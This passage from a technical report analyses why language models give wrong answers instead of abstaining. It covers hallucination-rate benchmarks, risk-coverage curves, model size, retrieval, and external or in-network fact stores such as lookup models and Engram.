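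The denominator also contains different questions for each model, covering about 21% of the test for Fable 5.2 and 52% for Argon. Questions that a very knowledgeable model fails to answer correctly are likely to be harder than average, and many of them probably concern obscure details of subjects the model knows well. Under those conditions, Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, and Cheang and colleagues found false associations to be most common. A model could therefore be better than others at recognizing when it doesn't know the answer to any given question and still have the worst rate on the questions it fails to answer correctly.

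Part of this may be a real effect of knowledge. If knowing a lot about a subject makes a model overconfident about the details it lacks, learning harms its reports of ignorance, at least on that subject. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both models fail to answer correctly and check which model abstains more often. That would remove any difference caused by the choice of questions, just as most of the gap between languages disappeared when Grimbly matched his English questions for difficulty.

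A low hallucination rate can also mislead. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, enough to rank fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. No model refused every question, but one skipped 58% of them. In the same tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. Grok 4 had a higher rate, 64%, but gave about as many right answers as wrong ones.

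The same caution applies to LFM3-1.7B. Its hallucination rate is 8%, so it gives more wrong answers than right ones unless its accuracy is above 7.4%. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard for version 1, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. These results show that a model can know little and abstain often, but not that knowing little makes a model good at telling which questions to skip.

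Finally, the hallucination rate depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on version 1 of the test. On version 1.1 the rate was 4%, though the model's accuracy barely changed (50% and 48%). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had almost the same hallucination rate on both versions (51% and 50%). New questions or a change in grading could each explain why Argon's rate fell and Astra's barely changed. A ten-point difference between models on one test may therefore not appear on another.

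### Comparing models at every level of caution

Any model can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions, so a single score mixes how well the model can tell what it knows with how cautious it is. A risk-coverage curve separates the two. To draw one, a researcher ranks a model's answers by confidence, then moves a cut-off down the ranking. For each cut-off, the curve plots coverage, the share of questions attempted (those above the cut-off), against risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

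Of the two calibrated models compared at the start, one got 45 of its 50 confident answers right and 15 of its 50 doubtful ones. If it gives only the confident answers, it attempts 50% of the questions with a risk of 10%. If it answers everything, the risk is 40%. Both points are on the same model's curve, but the hallucination rate is 5/55, or 9%, at the first and 100% at the second. The other model, which stated 60% confidence every time, has a flat curve because its risk is 40% however few questions it attempts.

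A lower curve doesn't always mean better self-knowledge, because the curve also depends on how much the model knows. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and can identify exactly which, its risk stays at zero until it has attempted 60 questions, then rises to 40% when it attempts all 100. For a model that knows 80 answers, the risk starts rising after 80 questions and reaches 20%. Self-knowledge should therefore be measured by how far a model's curve lies above the ideal curve for a model with the same knowledge. A user who just wants reliable answers can compare the models' curves directly.

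AA-Omniscience gives only one data point per setting. On version 1, GPT-6 Astra got 63% of questions right and about 19% wrong, while Argon got 50% right and 7% or 8% wrong. Their net scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42, but these figures don't show which model would do better if both were equally cautious.

Caution alone could explain such a difference if a model's confidence scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones well enough. To match Carbon on version 1.1, Fable 5.2 would have to withhold 21 of its 79 right answers and 7 or 8 of its 12 wrong ones. If its confidence scores for right and wrong answers formed two bell curves of equal width, this would take an AUROC of about 0.74 among the answers it now gives. Most of the published values collected by Yona and colleagues fall between 0.70 and 0.85, a range that includes 0.74. Fable 5.2 might not reach that value, since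 it has already skipped some of the questions on which its confidence was lowest, and the rest may be harder to sort. But a difference in caution could easily explain the gap between hallucination rates of 57% and 11%, even if the two models' confidence scores were equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis could collect full curves without much difficulty by running the test several times with different stated penalties, or by asking for a confidence score with every answer. It already asks for one in another test, HLE-Diamond, but for that test it publishes only the share of questions each model gets right.

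### Developers choose how readily a model answers

The hallucination rate can change substantially while knowledge stays about the same, as it did between two successive Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had the highest accuracy on the first version of the test, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it had the same 88% hallucination rate as its predecessor. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate 38 percentage points lower and almost the same accuracy. The table combines figures from an older Artificial Analysis leaderboard with those for Argon, all for version 1 of the test.

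| Model | Right | Wrong | Skipped or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 | 42 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro, and about 1 fewer right answer. If how much a model knows determined its hallucination rate, the rate should hardly have changed. Google probably changed how readily the model answers. In experiments, rewarding smaller models for abstaining produced the same kind of shift.

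The step to Argon removed another 14 or so wrong answers but lowered accuracy more, by 5 points. Argon is a newer and generally much stronger model, so it may well know more than Gemini 3.1 Pro does. In that case, Argon declines to answer more than 5 questions in 100 that it could have answered correctly, and the table understates how much its caution lowers its accuracy.

Hallucination rates have differed between companies since the test began. In the November 2025 results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates, and that the most accurate models did not lead on net score because they tended to guess. A year later, Google's models have the lowest rates among the leading models, and Anthropic's most knowledgeable model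 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. The companies have roughly changed places, which would be odd if broad knowledge determined the rate.

OpenAI's own comparison of two models supports the same conclusion. The models had nearly equal coverage, but their wrong answers correspond to hallucination rates of about 33% and 99%.

A correlation between accuracy and hallucination rate across models from different companies is weak evidence about cause. A company that wants the highest accuracy has a reason to train its model to guess. That alone would make accurate models look bad at admitting ignorance, even if knowing more had no effect on a model's ability to recognize what it doesn't know.

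### Do larger models admit less?

Larger models store more facts, so comparing models by size is another way to look for the effect. Developers rarely disclose the size of their most advanced models, which limits the comparison to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among these, Jackson and colleagues found a clear positive association between size and accuracy, but no consistent relationship between size and hallucination rate. Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on net score because it guessed less (its hallucination rate was 51%), and Nemotron Nano 9B V2 did better than some much larger models.

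This is weak evidence in either direction because the models differ in training data and post-training as well as size. More weights give a network more memory, which should make gaps easier to detect, but larger networks usually train on more text and use some of that memory to store more facts. The memory theorems are about bits per fact, so we can't derive a prediction from them using size alone.

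*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), an influential earlier study, did find that models admitted ignorance less often as they grew. The study compared older and newer models in OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and BLOOM, an open model built by a large group of researchers, on tasks ranging from addition and anagrams to questions about geography and science. Early models often avoided questions. The larger models with more post-training gave plausible but wrong answers much more often, including on hard questions where people checking the answers frequently missed the mistake.

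For models of that period, the finding fits the claim well. But size and post-training increased together over much of the comparison, so the study can't establish which mattered. The study also counted replies that failed to address the question as "avoidance", but a small base model that goes off topic isn't reporting its ignorance. The later Gemini models show that the trend was reversible.

Studies that control for more factors give mixed results. In tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, base models of nearly every size were well calibrated when they answered directly, though the larger ones could still have become somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

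*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that larger models can give more false answers. Knowledge overshadowing occurs when a model states a common fact in place of a rarer, similar one. For example, a training text might mention a hundred times that a company's engineers work in Berlin, and only once that its chip engineers work in Oslo. Asked about the chip engineers, a model may ignore the word "chip" and answer "Berlin". The researchers trained models on text in which they controlled how common each kind of statement was. The error rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of three quantities: how much more common the dominant fact was, how much longer its text was than the detail that distinguished the rarer case, and how large the model was.

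The last of these results gives reason to doubt that larger models will fix the problem by themselves, but it supports a narrower claim than the one about ignorance. The rarer fact was in the training text, so the model was wrong about something it had a chance to learn, much like a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The models also had no option to abstain. The researchers made models more accurate by changing only how they picked words, in a way that amplified the rarer fact, so the weights must have kept some trace of it.

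### The experiment that would settle it

None of these comparisons varies how much a model knows while keeping everything else the same. An experimenter could do so with invented people, whose birthdays, employers and home towns cannot be in any other text. One series of networks, all the same size, would be trained on the same ordinary text plus facts about, say, ten thousand, a million or a hundred million of these people. A second series would keep the number of facts constant and vary the number of weights.

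The experimenter would then train every network to abstain by the same method, basing the labels or rewards on what that network had learned. Otherwise the networks with more knowledge would learn to skip questions they could answer, or the ones with less would learn to guess. All the networks would get the same test questions, and none would have seen the answers. Half the questions would be about people absent from every training set, and half would be about a missing detail, such as a birthday, of people who were otherwise included. Adding questions whose answers each network had learned would allow the experimenter to draw risk-coverage curves and calculate AUROC. To check that a network was reporting on its own knowledge and not on how obscure a question looked, the experimenter could train two networks on equal numbers of different people and swap their questions.

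If discrimination stayed the same as knowledge grew, the differences between today's models would come from how developers train them. If it fell in networks of one size but recovered in larger ones, the cause would be too little memory. The original claim would gain real support only if discrimination kept falling as networks learned more, even when memory grew in step with the facts and the networks were trained equally well to abstain. This effect would most likely appear in the questions that ask for a missing detail about a familiar person.

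An easier check could use existing data from AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 topics, with no model best in all of them. A developer's general policy on guessing presumably applies to all topics alike, so researchers could test whether a single model is worse at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones on the topics it knows best. They would need the model's confidence in each answer, and the topics would still differ in difficulty, but the comparison would at least remove differences between companies.

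## Does keeping facts outside the network help it recognise gaps?

If a model fails to recognise gaps in its knowledge because it stores facts in shared weights, moving the facts into separate records should help. Gary Marcus's complaint that language models lack a database suggests the same remedy. Developers have built several kinds of external store, which allow a partial test of this explanation. The test is only partial because a store also adds facts, so a model may answer more questions correctly without getting better at noticing which ones it can't answer. It is therefore important to measure whether the model abstains when it can't answer, as well as how accurate its answers are.

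### Retrieving documents

The most common design for supplying facts from outside the network is retrieval-augmented generation. A developer splits a collection of documents into short passages. When a user asks a question, a search program ranks the passages by how well they match it and adds the best few to the prompt before the model answers. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard version that supplies the four best-matching passages from Wikipedia. This raised the share of hard factual questions that a model with 360 million weights answered correctly from 1.3% to 15.3%.

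This kind of search always returns four passages, even if none of them contains the answer, so the network has to detect that the answer is missing.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how often models notice that retrieved text is insufficient to answer a question. They called the text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the text was insufficient 55.4% of the time. They also measured how often three models declined to answer.

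| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is welcome, because the retrieved text often contained the answer. But when the text was insufficient, all the models gave many wrong answers instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may make a model more confident. A familiar name seems to have a similar effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it suppresses the model's refusal to answer even if the model lacks the fact. The models Joren and colleagues tested date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

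It can be hard to judge whether a passage settles a question. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the passage says that he lives in Paris. By the study's definition the passage is insufficient, because he might live in Paris, Texas. If the passage adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

Even so, after seeing one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judges on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases about whether a text was sufficient to answer a question. The same model often answered when the text was insufficient. It could apparently detect the problem when asked about it directly, but didn't act on it when answering. Distributed storage explains this poorly because the model can check the passages in its prompt, although it still has to judge whether its weights can supply whatever the passages leave out. Training is a more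 likely cause. When a small Llama model answered with retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues roughly halved its wrong answers by changing only the reward for abstaining.

The models in Joren's study answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the text was insufficient, so a rule to abstain in every such case would lose correct answers. The researchers believe this was mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. Sometimes the text supplied one missing step, and sometimes the model guessed between two options. The researchers therefore used both a judgment of sufficiency and the model's own confidence to decide when it should abstain. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised accuracy on the questions the models answered by up to about 10%, though it made no difference for one model on Musique.

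### Looking facts up instead of memorizing them

A network that uses retrieval still stores facts in its weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start. Later work calls their designs limited memory language models.

The researchers had another model go through Wikipedia and insert a database lookup before each specific fact. Before the date in "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", for example, it inserted a lookup containing the name "Napoleon", the relation "Birth Date" and the date itself as the returned value. They left the returned values out of the training loss, so the network was not trained to predict them. It learned when to start a lookup, what to look up and how to continue once it had the result.

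When the finished model writes a lookup, a program finds the closest match among 54.6 million records. If the similarity is below 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, the program returns "unknown".

This design comes closest, of those considered here, to a database returning an empty result, but the researchers had not trained the model to use that result. They built the records from the training text, so every lookup in that text had succeeded. They describe the model's behavior after "unknown" as "untrained" and leave it for future work. When they tested the model on completing factual statements, they discarded failed lookups and let it answer from its weights.

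The store did improve accuracy. In biographies written by a model with the store and 382 million weights, a reference source supported 31.9% of the claims, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size. Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large, scored 34.0%.

Feldman and colleagues developed the design further. Their model produces a marker instead of writing out a query, and the program uses the model's activations at that point to search for a matching record. If no record has a similarity of at least 0.7, the model continues like an ordinary language model and guesses. The table shows the percentage of right answers from models with 360 million weights. The PopQA questions are about rarely viewed Wikipedia subjects, and SimpleQA Verified is the set of hard questions mentioned earlier.

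| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary model with retrieved documents | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 |
| Lookup model | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 |
| Lookup model with lookups blocked | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 |
| Lookup model forced to begin with a lookup | 43.3 | 53.3 | 27.6 |

Blocking the lookups removed most of the right answers, so the model did depend on the outside store for these facts. But wrong answers and abstentions get the same score, so the scores can't show whether the model recognized its gaps. The biographies are more informative. Even with lookups, a reference source supported only 33% of their claims, so the model wrote much that its store did not support or that it had looked up wrongly.

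The researchers also examined 100 of the PopQA questions, of which the model got 45 wrong. In 32 of these cases, it did a lookup at the right point but got back records without the answer. When asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, for instance, it retrieved the name of a cinematographer. In another 12, it never looked up the fact in question. When asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not its screenwriter. Forcing a lookup before the answer retrieved the right name. In the remaining case, the model had the right record but didn't use it.

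Storing facts in separate records doesn't guarantee a clear "not found", because the search has to tolerate differences in wording. The 54.6 million records in Zhao's database use 8.5 million different relation names, many of which presumably mean the same thing. An exact search for "date of birth" would miss a record labeled "Birth Date". A similarity search would find it, but may also return a record about the wrong person or relation. Raising the similarity threshold would exclude some of these false matches, but also some correct ones.

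### Lookup tables inside the network

DeepSeek's Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), puts the store inside the model. It is designed to save the network from working out familiar phrases such as "Princess of Wales" layer by layer. Engram applies several hash functions to the last two or three pieces of text and uses the results as positions in large tables. Each position holds a list of numbers learned in training. Engram joins the retrieved lists together, processes them and adds the result to the network's activations.

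A lookup in these tables cannot fail, because every phrase leads to some entry in each table, even one that never occurred in training. Many phrases also share each entry. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion weights in such tables, each with about 16 million entries. The vocabulary in Cheng's experiments had roughly 99,000 pieces after merging variants such as capitalized forms. That allows almost 10 billion pairs, or about 600 for every entry in a table of that size. Most of those pairs never occur in real text, but *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) points out that a collision, where two phrases share an entry, can still return an irrelevant one. Using several hash functions makes collisions less harmful, as it does in a Bloom filter. However, a Bloom filter can reject a new word when it finds a 0, and Engram has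 no equivalent.

What it has instead is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies whatever the tables return. Leaving aside learned scaling factors, the formula is

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−√d cos θ)),

where θ is the angle between the network's current activations and a transformed version of the retrieved entries, and d is the number of activations. In Cheng's larger models, d is 2,560, so √d is about 51. If the two lists of numbers point in unrelated directions, at a right angle, cos θ is 0 and the gate is half open. If cos θ is −0.1, the gate falls to 0.006. An irrelevant entry is therefore not enough to close the gate. The network has to learn to make irrelevant entries point slightly away from the context.

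A closed gate could serve as a rough "not found" signal. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes how gates in models from DeepSeek and Qwen suppress entries that conflict with the context. In the examples Cheng and colleagues give, the gate opens at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great", so it signals a familiar phrase, much like the features for known names in Gemma and Claude. It would not reveal that the model lacks a particular fact about Alexander.

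*Think Twice* (2026) reports that two language models with similar tables learned to keep their gates almost completely closed, with average values of 0.0031 or less, and attributes this partly to collisions. We can learn little about any one phrase from a gate that stays shut for nearly everything. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) found that, in image generators, a gate fixed at 0.10 or 0.25 worked at least as well as a learned one. This may not apply to text, but it shows that a network can benefit from the tables without using the gate to select among their contents.

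Engram's effect on factual accuracy was modest. A 27-billion-weight model with Engram scored 50.7% on TriviaQA and 19.4% on PopQA, compared with 48.8% and 19.2% for a model of the same total size without it. When the researchers switched the tables off, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score, though this exaggerates the tables' importance because the network had never trained without them. The researchers did not measure abstention.

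Engram is a poor test of whether distributed storage causes the problem, because its tables are also a distributed representation by this report's definition. Each phrase uses many entries, and many phrases share each entry.

### What an empty result means

When a search finds nothing, the fact may be false or the store may be incomplete. If an airline's timetable shows no Sunday flight from Oslo to Rome, the airline doesn't fly that route on Sundays. But a database of biographies may list no spouse for someone either because the person is single or because the compilers didn't know. Treating everything absent from a store as false is called the closed-world assumption. It is safe only if the store is complete, and a store may be complete on one subject and patchy on another. For example, a database could easily list all of a country's presidents, but almost certainly not all of their childhood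 friends.

A system can say "I have no record of a spouse" without assuming that its store of facts is complete, but it needs that assumption to say "she never married". Ackermann and Emanuilov's Licensing Oracle likewise avoided false answers by blocking every answer it could not confirm, but such a check also blocks true answers that are missing from the store.

If a search of the outside store finds nothing, the system may still have the fact, because the network may have learned it in training. That is why the models in Joren's study could answer many questions when the text they were given was insufficient. As long as the network itself holds facts, checking the outside store isn't enough to determine whether it should abstain.

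### Karpathy's cognitive core

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that pre-training does two unrelated things. It fills a network with knowledge, and it develops its ability to solve problems. He thinks the knowledge may hold models back because they rely on it too much. He would like to remove most of it and keep a "cognitive core", which he guesses might need only about a billion weights. He said that such a model "knows that it doesn't know" when asked for a fact it lacks, though it might have to look up the answer.

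Keeping facts outside the network would probably help it recognise gaps. A model that stored no specific facts could follow a simple rule of looking up every name, date and number. It would not need to use memory to tell the facts it had learned from similar ones it had not.

The lookup models are the best evidence that keeping facts outside the network can work on a small scale. They learned to look up specific facts. On five tests of language understanding and common sense, Feldman's web-trained model averaged 55.1%, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary model. Cheng's results also suggest that recall and reasoning are partly separable. With its tables switched off, Cheng's model kept 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension but less than half on factual knowledge.

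However, the lookup models learned where a fact belongs in a sentence, not whether they know it. They also sometimes misjudged when to look facts up. Forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 wrong answers on PopQA but spoiled 63 right ones, so neither the model's own choice nor always looking things up was best. Joren and colleagues found that the smaller models of 2024 often gave wrong answers or abstained even when the retrieved text was sufficient, so a core that knows when to search would still have to read the results well.

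The blogger Sean Goedecke raises a more basic objection, that reasoning may itself depend on a great deal of background knowledge. Searching certainly can depend on it. When asked who wrote *Rage*, Feldman's model retrieved Bob Woodward, while the test expected Jonathan Kellerman. At least five books have that title, and a model that didn't know this would have no obvious reason to ask which one the user meant.

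Karpathy accepts part of this objection. He told Patel that a model needs some knowledge, because you "can't think in your head" if you have to look everything up, and he would keep a basic curriculum without the esoteric facts. The core would then still have to distinguish the facts it contains from those it lacks. This could be easier than it is for today's models if developers chose the curriculum by a simple rule, such as keeping what a school textbook covers and having the model look up the rest. A core made by shrinking an existing model might keep an irregular mixture of facts, and it would need some other way to tell which ones it had kept.
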